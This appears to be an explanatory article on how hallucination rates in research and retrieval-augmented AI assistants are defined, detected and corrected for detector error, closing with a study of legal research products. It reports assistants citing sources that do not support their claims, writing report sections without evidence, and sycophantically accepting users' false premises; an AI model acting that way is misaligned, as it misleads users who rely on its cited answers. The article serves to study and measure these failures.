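# Measuring hallucination rates in deployed research and retrieval-augmented assistants

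## What counts as a hallucination, and what a rate is made of

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that a system presents as fact although it is false or its source does not support it. The term mostly concerns large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write by predicting the next word. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for and got three different wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and the name of an investment fund. The paper traces such errors partly to the first stage of training. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. In the paper's simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model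 will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Around 2000, computer vision researchers used "hallucination" approvingly, for plausible detail that software adds to a blurred image. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of the newer sense and found 333, with no consistent usage among them. Some critics dislike the metaphor because software has no senses to deceive and because the term borrows from mental illness; proposed replacements include "confabulation" and "fact fabrication". *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not combine their figures into one estimate, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

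### From a question to a cited answer

A language model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data. A retrieval-augmented assistant works around this by fetching documents when the user asks a question and writing its answer from them. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the basic design as a fixed sequence in which the system searches once, takes the best-matching passages, and writes the answer. Errors can enter at every step.

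The assistant starts from the user's question, which is often too vague to search on. For example, someone who asks when "the Ebola vaccine" was approved hasn't said which vaccine or regulator they mean, so the assistant may look up a different approval from the one they intended.

The search typically converts the question and the stored documents into lists of numbers and fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Closeness reflects topic, so a search about Ebola vaccine approval can return pages about the vaccines that never mention approval. The search is also less reliable when the answer requires combining two dissimilar documents, because a single search may find only one of them.

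Next, the assistant gives the model a set number of top passages. If it gives too few, the one with the answer may be missing. Adding more makes the input longer, and models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long input, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle".

The model then writes its answer from the passages and what it learned in training. In the basic design it cannot search again partway through, so when the passages lack the answer it may fill the gap with something plausible. Many of the resulting errors are small distortions of real material. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed hallucinations in 59 of the audited items. Of these, 42% were wrong numerical thresholds, 24% were changes in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% were fabricated attributions, the rarest type.

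Citations come last. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) explains that some systems produce them along with the text, while others finish the text and then look for sources to attach. Either kind of system can link a sentence based on one page to a different page. A system that adds citations afterwards can also attach a respectable source to a sentence that the model wrote from memory. Nothing in the basic design checks that the linked page opens or supports the sentence.

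A deep research agent repeats these steps many times before it writes a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes the loop as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize, and lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the products that work roughly this way. The tools can be very simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent with three actions: run a web search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets; open a page; or stop. The agent chooses each action based on what it has found so far.

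The loop lets an agent recover from a bad search, which the basic design cannot do, but it also adds ways to fail. Yu and colleagues list dead links, pages that block automated readers, agents that rely on snippets without opening the page, and agents that stop before they have enough evidence. When sources conflict, an agent may follow the first one it found. When the report's outline calls for a section on which the search found little, the model may write the section from its training anyway. Yu and colleagues call this "synthesis hallucination".

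An agent can also base a later step on an earlier mistake. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents through 100 questions picked or altered to provoke errors. Even on these hard questions, the five agents whose planning was visible based only 0.2% to 1.8% of their planned actions on something they had hallucinated earlier. But for the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third of the run, when the most steps were left to be affected.

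### Three tests of a cited statement

Anyone checking a cited statement can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the statement is true. A source that does not exist is a fabrication. A real source cited for something it does not contain is a misrepresentation. The answers to the three questions can easily differ. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a reply that gives that date but cites a nonexistent paper makes a true statement with a fabricated source.

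| Reply and its citation | Source exists? | Source supports it? | Statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved in 2019", citing a journal article that nobody wrote | No | No | Yes |
| "Approved in 2019", citing a real book printed in 2010 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Approved in 2017", citing a real web page with that wrong date | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Rejected in 2019", citing a real news report of the approval | Yes | No | No |

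The first two replies would pass a check for truth alone, and the third would pass a check against its sources alone. Researchers often call truth "factuality" and agreement with the supplied material "faithfulness", as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) does. Definitions of hallucination tend to emphasize one or the other. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the model's training data supports it.

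Cited pages often exist but don't support the claims they are cited for. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports and then fetched the cited pages. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. The pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. The paper calls this last measure "Fact Check" and describes it as factual accuracy, but it measures only whether the cited page supports the claim. Even a true claim fails if the page leaves it out, so a score of 39% does not mean that 61% of the claims were false.

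Other labels need the same care. Zhan and colleagues call a claim a "fabrication" if nothing in the agent's recorded search supports it, even if every document it cites is real. In *BIOGEN* (2025), a system that interprets data on antibiotic resistance, the "hallucination rate" is the share of outputs without a verifiable identifier such as a PubMed number. An output that gives a genuine number for an irrelevant paper therefore doesn't count as a hallucination.

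Some studies divide the tests more finely. In *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbots on a urological condition, two reviewers allowed for cases where a link led to a page other than the named source but the page still contained the information. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which grades Chinese legal research reports, divides support into fidelity (whether the report describes the law or case correctly) and applicability (whether the law or case backs the point at issue). A lawyer can summarize a real judgment accurately but cite it for an argument it does not help. For health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* would add a test of whether the source is good enough for the user's purpose.

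*CompareDR* (2026) separates support from truth most strictly. Its grading instructions require one verdict on the original citation and another on the fact, and graders may not use other sources to make up for a citation that fails. Failure to obtain a page does not count as a contradiction. This rule matters for web sources because software that only tests whether a link opens has trouble telling a paywalled page from an invented one. Onweller and colleagues' link test gives both a zero.

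### Unit, denominator and refusals

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated units divided by the number of units checked. To interpret one, a reader needs to know the unit (a claim, a citation, an answer or a whole document), which units make up the denominator, and how questions the assistant declines to answer are handled.

Suppose that researchers put 100 questions to an assistant. It declines 20 and answers 80, with 10 citations in each answer, which makes 800 citations. They find that 24 of these are fabricated and that the 24 fall in 12 answers. The rate is then:

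- 24 of 800, or 3% of citations
- 12 of 80, or 15% of answers given
- 12 of 100, or 12% of questions asked

All three are correct, but a reader can't work out the second from the first without knowing how the errors cluster. If the 24 fabrications had fallen in 24 different answers, 30% of the answers would have contained one. If they had all fallen in three answers, under 4% would have been affected, and the citation rate would still have been 3%. The rate per citation is useful to someone choosing which references to check, while a lawyer who will file the whole answer has more use for the rate per answer.

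Refusals can affect the error rate even more. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their accuracy was similar, at 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. These figures can produce three different error rates.

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
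|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Answers given | 54% | 76% |
| All responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

Each of these rules is in use. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions. It reports wrong answers as a share of answers given as a separate error rate, and says that accuracy on answered questions "must always be read together with coverage", meaning the share of questions answered. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses the last rule in the table. Jackson, Keating and colleagues, who designed the firm's test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), wanted to know how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer. The resulting rate is easy to misread because it can be high even when a model gets few questions wrong. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*,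 Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it is wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its "hallucination rate" is a little over half, because it is calculated only on the 21% of questions the model did not answer correctly.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models for computer code and counted references to nonexistent software packages. As a share of all packages mentioned, GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate of the five, at 5.02%. As a share of all requests, it had the best, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. Without those prompts, its rate rises to about 3.1%, in the middle of the five.

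A rate can also be misleading when its denominator leaves out many of the queries. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, every link from the open-source model Pixtral Large worked, which was true of only one other model. But Pixtral Large produced valid citations for only 17% of the queries, and the link score doesn't cover the rest.

Even the unit to count is not obvious when an answer runs to several pages. Kalai and colleagues note that responses with multiple vague claims make hallucinations hard to count. Onweller and colleagues split reports into sentences and assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. Many models cite this way, but if a source supports only the last of four sentences, this method counts three failures. Zhan and colleagues broke reports down further, into single claims. The numerator is also uncertain because the people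 and automatic checkers that label errors make mistakes. In the cardiology study, 235 of the automatic checker's 606 flags were wrong.

### Whose error rate?

"Hallucination rate" often refers to any of four quantities: the error rate of a model, of a product as sold, of the work people produce with that product, or of the work in which someone noticed an error.

Jackson and colleagues tested models without documents or a search tool, because they wanted to measure what the models knew. A product adds to the model a search engine, hidden instructions, filters and a way of displaying sources. Any of these can raise or lower the hallucination rate, and two companies can sell quite different products built on the same model. The 17% to 33% that a Stanford-led team found for commercial legal research tools is a product rate. Zhan and colleagues also measured products, testing agents such as Gemini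 and Perplexity through their public web interfaces, but their deliberately difficult questions make the results a poor guide to ordinary use. Onweller and colleagues' results fall between model and product rates, because they ran each model inside a research agent that is not a commercial product, with their own instructions about search and citation.

Work that people produce with an assistant may not contain fewer fabricated references than the assistant's raw answers, although a careful user would remove them. *Evolving Consultation*, a study of eye doctors, put the proportion of hallucinated references at 44% in responses that doctors had prepared with help from ChatGPT-4o, against 5% in the chatbot's own answers. The study did not test the difference statistically, and one possible explanation it gives is that the doctors replaced references to Japanese textbooks that they had used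 at first. The result is still a reason not to treat a product's error rate as the error rate of its users. There is little research on what happens between the assistant's answer and the user's finished work. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that the technical literature has become increasingly precise about how often models hallucinate but hardly measures what users make of it.

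Errors that somebody noticed are an even smaller group. If 50 of 1,000 documents contain a fabricated citation and readers catch 10 of them, the noticed errors are found in 1% of the documents, while the true rate is 5%. Someone who has only the 10 cases can't calculate either figure. A rise from 10 cases to 20 also doesn't show that the tools have got worse, because people may be producing more documents with them, or readers may have started to check.

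## How a fabricated output is detected, and how detectors err

A hallucination is counted only after a person or program has labelled it as one. Any procedure that does this is a detector. A detector's recall is the share of hallucinations it flags, its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs it leaves unflagged. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but zero specificity.

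### Looking up the reference and the quotation

The simplest check is to look up the citation in an index. A US case citation such as "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762" gives the parties' names, the volume, the series of law reports and the page where the decision begins. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a lookup service from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The service compares citations with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it cannot find. A match shows only that the case exists, so the check can miss a real case cited for a point it doesn't support.

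No index is complete, so a citation's absence from one does not prove that it was fabricated. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could draft with chatbots. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, mostly citations that use numbering from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. A rule that treats every missing entry as a fabrication would wrongly flag about one in ten citations in these briefs.

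The quickest way to check a reference to a scientific paper is to look up its DOI, a permanent identifier that many publishers assign. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested this on 2,526 genuine and hallucinated references. Checking the DOI alone caught 22% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. It missed most hallucinated references because they can carry a real DOI or none at all. Flagging every reference without a DOI would wrongly flag many genuine ones, since only 46% of them had one.

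The next check is whether the case name matches the volume and page number. One citation that Liu and colleagues found in a chatbot's draft was "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page exist, but a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, begins there, so a lookup by number alone would pass the citation. For a scientific reference, the checker compares the title, authors, year and journal or conference, and must decide how much difference to tolerate. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) combines the comparisons into one score and treats 80 or more as verified, 60 to 79 as a partial match and anything lower as a likely hallucination. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) also has a middle verdict, "potential".

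The middle category matters because people disagree about what belongs in it. Citing a real paper with the wrong conference is an error, but it may be a human mistake. When Kim and colleagues rescored the types of error in which a real work is cited inaccurately, a different detector ranked first.

Searching more databases can increase false positives as well as recall. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per reference, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of genuine references it flagged also rose, from 41% to 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share more than tripled. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database covers only part of the literature. They recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with the record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

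To check a quotation, the detector needs the full text of the source. A program can search for the exact words, but it will fail to match quotations with legitimate differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking" or brackets that a lawyer adds to mark a change. Page numbers are harder to check because free copies of court opinions often lack the official ones. In Liu and colleagues' study, about a fifth of the opinions that the AI agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Word-for-word matching also cannot detect a misleading quotation. For example, a brief may accurately quote a sentence in which the court is only describing an argument it goes on to reject.

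### Judging whether a source supports a claim

The two main kinds of software that can make this judgment are entailment models and AI judges. An entailment model is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. An AI judge is a general language model that receives the claim, the source and grading instructions. Researchers usually test both against human graders, who also disagree with one another.

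The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has run some of the largest comparisons. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe grading each sentence as "full support" if the cited passage backs everything in it, "partial support" if the passage backs some of it, and "no support" if the passage backs none of it or the sentence has no citation. To save money, the assessors read only the first source cited for each sentence, so a sentence can fail even if its second source supports it.

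TREC combines the grades into two scores that describe the assistant's answer rather than a detector. Weighted precision is the share of citations that support their sentences, and weighted recall is the share of sentences that their citations support. Both give half credit for partial support. If an answer has three sentences, one fully supported, one partly supported and one uncited, its weighted precision is 0.75 and its weighted recall is 0.5.

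In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), human assessors and GPT-4o independently graded how well each passage supported its sentence in the same 6,742 pairs. They gave the same grade 56% of the time. The humans found no support in 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o in only 18%, so the choice of grader alone could roughly halve or double the measured rate. The two still ranked the competing systems in much the same order, which suggests that an AI judge can be good enough to compare assistants even when it can't accurately measure how often they err.

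On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and their agreement with it rose to 72%. Some of that increase may have come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o, and the questions were also different.

Raw agreement can be flattering when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that two raters each call 90% of claims supported. Even if they assigned their labels at random, they would agree on 82% of claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

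kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 91% of claims, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To study the disagreements at TREC, another human judge regraded 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both values are low, but the difference suggests that many of the disagreements were not GPT-4o's mistakes.

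Researchers also validate AI judges by checking whether their scores match people's preferences between whole reports. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found that this works best for ranking systems against each other. To learn whether a judge grades citations correctly, researchers need experts to grade the citations themselves. In the benchmark they studied, the judge can award half credit even when it has only the source's title.

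### Checking truth against outside evidence

Cited sources may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively, so checking whether a statement is true requires searching beyond them. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) has an AI agent look for evidence on a report's main checkable statements and label each one "right", "wrong" or "unknown". A statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate details counts as wrong. The agent skips less important sentences, so the result is not an error rate for the whole report.

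Checking claims is difficult even for experts in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from deep research reports on questions the specialists had proposed. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, of which 23 were sound and 120 had been altered to make them wrong. The experts judged 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%). At most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been sound claims they rejected, so at least 33 were false claims they accepted.

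The researchers then gave the experts verdicts and evidence from AI agents. Where an agent disagreed with the current label, the expert decided which case was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The experts usually rejected the agents' wrong verdicts. The paper reports that they did so on 13.3% of the hidden claims and were misled on 2.8%. But labelling 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 hours of expert time.

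Automatic fact-checkers err in opposite directions. SAFE, which searches Google and reads the snippets, accepted only 41% of the claims that experts' final labels marked as supported. It tends to reject a claim when its search fails. GPT-Researcher, a research agent adapted as a fact-checker, accepted 99% of the supported claims but, judging by its published scores, caught only about a fifth of the unsupported ones. A checker built for the same study, which asks detailed follow-up questions about each document, reached 83% accuracy with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5.

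### A benchmark of altered legal citations

Liu and colleagues at Princeton built LePhantomCite, a test set whose tasks range from simple lookups to judging whether a source supports a claim. It contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them hallucinated. A thousand of the excerpts come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided, taken from an earlier study. The researchers checked each statement against Westlaw and found only 42 accurate.

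The five error types are based on mistakes that judges have described in real cases. According to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a post by the same authors on Princeton's technology policy blog, a database lookup can identify the first two types in the table below. Identifying the others requires the text of the opinion.

| Error type | How it appears in the benchmark | Number | Recall of the GPT-5 agent |
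|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | An invented volume, series and page | 158 | 100% |
| Mismatched name | The name or number of another real case | 189 | 100% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same opinion | 177 | 53% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 167 | 95% |
| Misrepresentation | A false account of what the court decided | 416 | 83% |

The researchers tested detectors on 390 of the excerpts. The GPT-5 agent could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and look for passages in them. It found 84.4% of the planted errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without these tools. The result for wrong pages is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, and missing page numbers explain much of the difficulty in detecting these errors. The agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which accounted for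 over a third of the errors it missed.

Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and falls closer to the lower of the two. The paper reports recall of 84.4% and precision of about 41%, which give an F1 of 55.0%. At that precision, a clerk using the agent would investigate about three false alarms for every two real errors. Some of the false alarms were genuine citations missing from CourtListener. The test set has 132 such citations. The GPT-5 agent flagged 25% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them in other ways, such as finding opinions that cite the same case.

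A newer system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.8, reached 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall, for an F1 of 68.8%. Its F1 is higher than the GPT-5 agent's, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A court that wants to catch every fabrication might still prefer the GPT-5 agent and accept the extra checking.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. The paper lists 17, including "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and a quotation that reads "so theoretical and broad" where the court wrote "so abstract and sweeping". The researchers corrected their labels, but they found these mistakes by examining the GPT-5 agent's flags, so any that the agent missed still count as sound citations. All of these briefs were filed before 2022, so a wrong citation is not in itself evidence of AI use.

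About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are hallucinated, far more than one would expect in ordinary court filings. Recall on a test set like this may carry over to real documents, but precision will not, because it depends on how common the errors are. (The same paper also tests how often eight ChatGPT models invent citations, which is a question about chatbots rather than detectors.)

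### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

A detector's flags include the hallucinations it catches and the sound outputs it flags by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They count a correct answer as the positive result, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here. The formula works for any yes-or-no detector that does better than chance, including software for detecting AI-written text.

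Suppose a detector with 90% recall and 97% specificity flags 5% of 10,000 citations. The true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%, so about 230 citations are hallucinated. The detector catches 207 of them, but it also flags 3% of the 9,770 sound citations, or 293. Over half of its 500 flags are false, and the raw rate is more than twice the true one.

The same detector performs very differently when hallucinations are more or less common:

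| True rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.1% | 93% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 2.3% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 13% |

With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below about 23% and too low when it is above that. As hallucinations become rarer, the flagged share approaches the detector's false alarm rate of 3% and depends little on the documents. If the true rate fell nearly fivefold, from 2.3% to 0.5%, the share of flagged citations would drop by only about a third.

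Kim and colleagues calculated how the detectors they tested would perform if 2% of references were hallucinated, a rate they consider realistic for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independent tools, but only about 16% of its flags would be correct. In 1,000 references, it would catch 9 or 10 of the 20 hallucinated ones and wrongly flag 49 genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 18 but wrongly flag about 158. Combining Sonnet 4.6 with the team's own lookup tool worked far better, with 99% recall and a 3.7% false positive rate, though about two-thirds of the flags would still be wrong. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the lookup tool alongside the benchmark.

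*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which human annotators had found 20 hallucinations. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B trained for the task found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so 93% of its flags were false. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the sound reviews, or about three. Very high specificity is possible on some tasks, though 20 hallucinations are too few to measure recall reliably. Detectors that use signals from inside the model as it writes also raise many false flags. *FACTUM* (2026) raised precision from 20% to 33% on one model. Nobody can use such a method on a commercial product without access to the model's internals.

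### Repairing an estimate by hand

The correction requires the detector's recall and specificity, which researchers can estimate by hand-checking a sample of its labels that includes outputs it did not flag. *Hallucination Detector* tested its method only on 100 references already known to be fake, which measures recall but, as the paper acknowledges, leaves precision unknown. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) used software to pick suspicious references from about 740,000 in conference papers, then checked those by hand. The hand check removes false alarms but doesn't find errors that the software missed, so the paper describes its count as a lower bound.

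Researchers can fill the gap by checking samples of both flagged and unflagged citations. In the example of 10,000 citations, they might check 100 of the 500 flagged citations and find that 41 are actual hallucinations, which suggests 205 among all the flagged ones. They might then check 500 of the 9,500 unflagged citations and find one more hallucination, which suggests another 19. The total estimate is 224, or 2.2%, close to the 2.3% from the formula. The estimate for the unflagged citations is uncertain because finding one hallucination in 500 is statistically compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 105 among all 9,500.

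Small samples can leave the formula's answer just as uncertain. If researchers check 100 sound citations and the detector wrongly flags three, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If the detector then flags 5% of citations, the true fabrication rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5%. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, researchers would need to check about 1,100 sound citations. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 hand-labelled answers give a confidence interval just under 10 points wide. That might be enough to distinguish an assistant with a 40% error rate from one with 60%, but it is of little use for a rate near 2%.

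When calibrating their AI judge, Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. A sample of that size can expose serious faults but cannot measure small error rates. That limit matters less for their results than it would for a count of fabrications, because their judge found unsupported claims to be common with every model.

The hand-checked sample should also resemble the outputs being measured, since a detector's error rates can change. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test of Claude Opus 4.7 four months later, it flagged 15% of genuine references, up from 7%. Rewording the instructions changed this share by 10 to 37 percentage points for the same model. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of genuine references to recent papers, most of them published after its training data ended, compared with 41% for older papers.

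Finally, the people who label the sample make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if researchers treat human labels as the truth, they measure how well the detector agrees with the labellers, and the labellers' errors carry through to the corrected rate. Researchers can adjust for this if they know the labellers' error rates and if the labellers and the detector err independently. Their errors may not be independent if both tend to accept the same fluent, plausible mistakes. One way to measure the labellers' error rates is to use hidden test claims like those Huang and colleagues used. A careful search usually settles whether a court case exists, but when experts label disputed scientific claims, their error rate may be higher than the hallucination rate they are trying to measure.

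## Tests of legal research products with preset questions

When researchers write the questions in advance, they can work out the right answers before grading a product, which makes labelling easier than for disputed claims in an open-ended report. This design works well for law because a statute or court decision settles many questions. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate the legal research market. Both launched AI research assistants in late 2023 and promoted them as an answer to hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

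*AI on Trial*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. The figures come from a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, who tested models that had no documents to search. For questions about what a case had decided, they counted an answer as hallucinated if the model contradicted itself on a second attempt, which misses any error the model repeats. Of the 300 answers that Liu and colleagues reused in LePhantomCite, 115 were originally labeled sound, but only 42 were accurate.

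### The Stanford-led test of Lexis and Westlaw

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) reports the first preregistered test of retrieval-based legal products. It appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and in a journal in April 2025, but all the results describe the products as they were in spring 2024. The team publicly filed its plan and questions before running the test, so it could not keep only the questions that made a product fail. However, it had already tried one question before filing, and it reworded a few others afterward. Without the reworded questions, the hallucination rates are one to four percentage points lower.

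The test had 202 queries. Eighty were general research questions, such as bar exam problems and requests to state a well-known rule. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as questions about issues on which federal appeals courts disagree or law that a recent decision had changed. Thirty were requests for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 had a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

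The researchers pasted each query into a new conversation in three products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search their companies' collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the team gave GPT-4 the same queries without any documents. They told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so it may have given wrong answers to some queries it would otherwise have declined.

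Graders first decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, even if it had no bearing on the question. A partial answer with no false statement counted as correct. For correct answers, the graders then looked at the citations:

- **Grounded:** the key statements cite legal sources that support them and apply to the question.
- **Misgrounded:** a key statement cites a source that does not support it or does not apply, such as a case that a later court has overruled.
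- **Ungrounded:** a key statement has no citation.

The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, incomplete if it is a refusal or is ungrounded, and accurate if it is correct and grounded. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
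| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, without documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to little more than a third of the queries. Its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded almost as often as GPT-4's. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than Westlaw's tool but also answered more queries accurately, because it left fewer incomplete.

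With 202 queries, sampling error alone gives the hallucination rates a range of about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 39% for Westlaw's tool. To check the grading, a fourth grader independently labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 41 of them (85.4%, kappa 0.77). This agreement was far better than at TREC. Grading disagreements could produce the gap between Lexis and Westlaw only if they ran mostly in one direction.

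### How the products failed

Most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues published involve real sources. When they asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with an opinion by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched the fictional judge's first name with the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther.

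In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck the law down. Ask Practical Law AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although all three articles it cited discuss the ruling that ended the test.

Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not cited the decision. When describing a case about the online game Second Life, the tool presented the defendant company's announcement about intellectual property as the court's view. It also described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, one of the few outright fabrications among the examples.

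Most of these answers would pass a link check. To find the errors, a lawyer would have to read enough of the cited case to distinguish the court's decision from the arguments it describes, and then check whether a later court had overruled the case.

The products show which documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers to look for likely causes of hallucinations. A hallucination could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about the documents, which contributed to 61%, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool. Agreement with a user's mistaken premise, known as sycophancy, contributed to at most 6% of each product's hallucinations.

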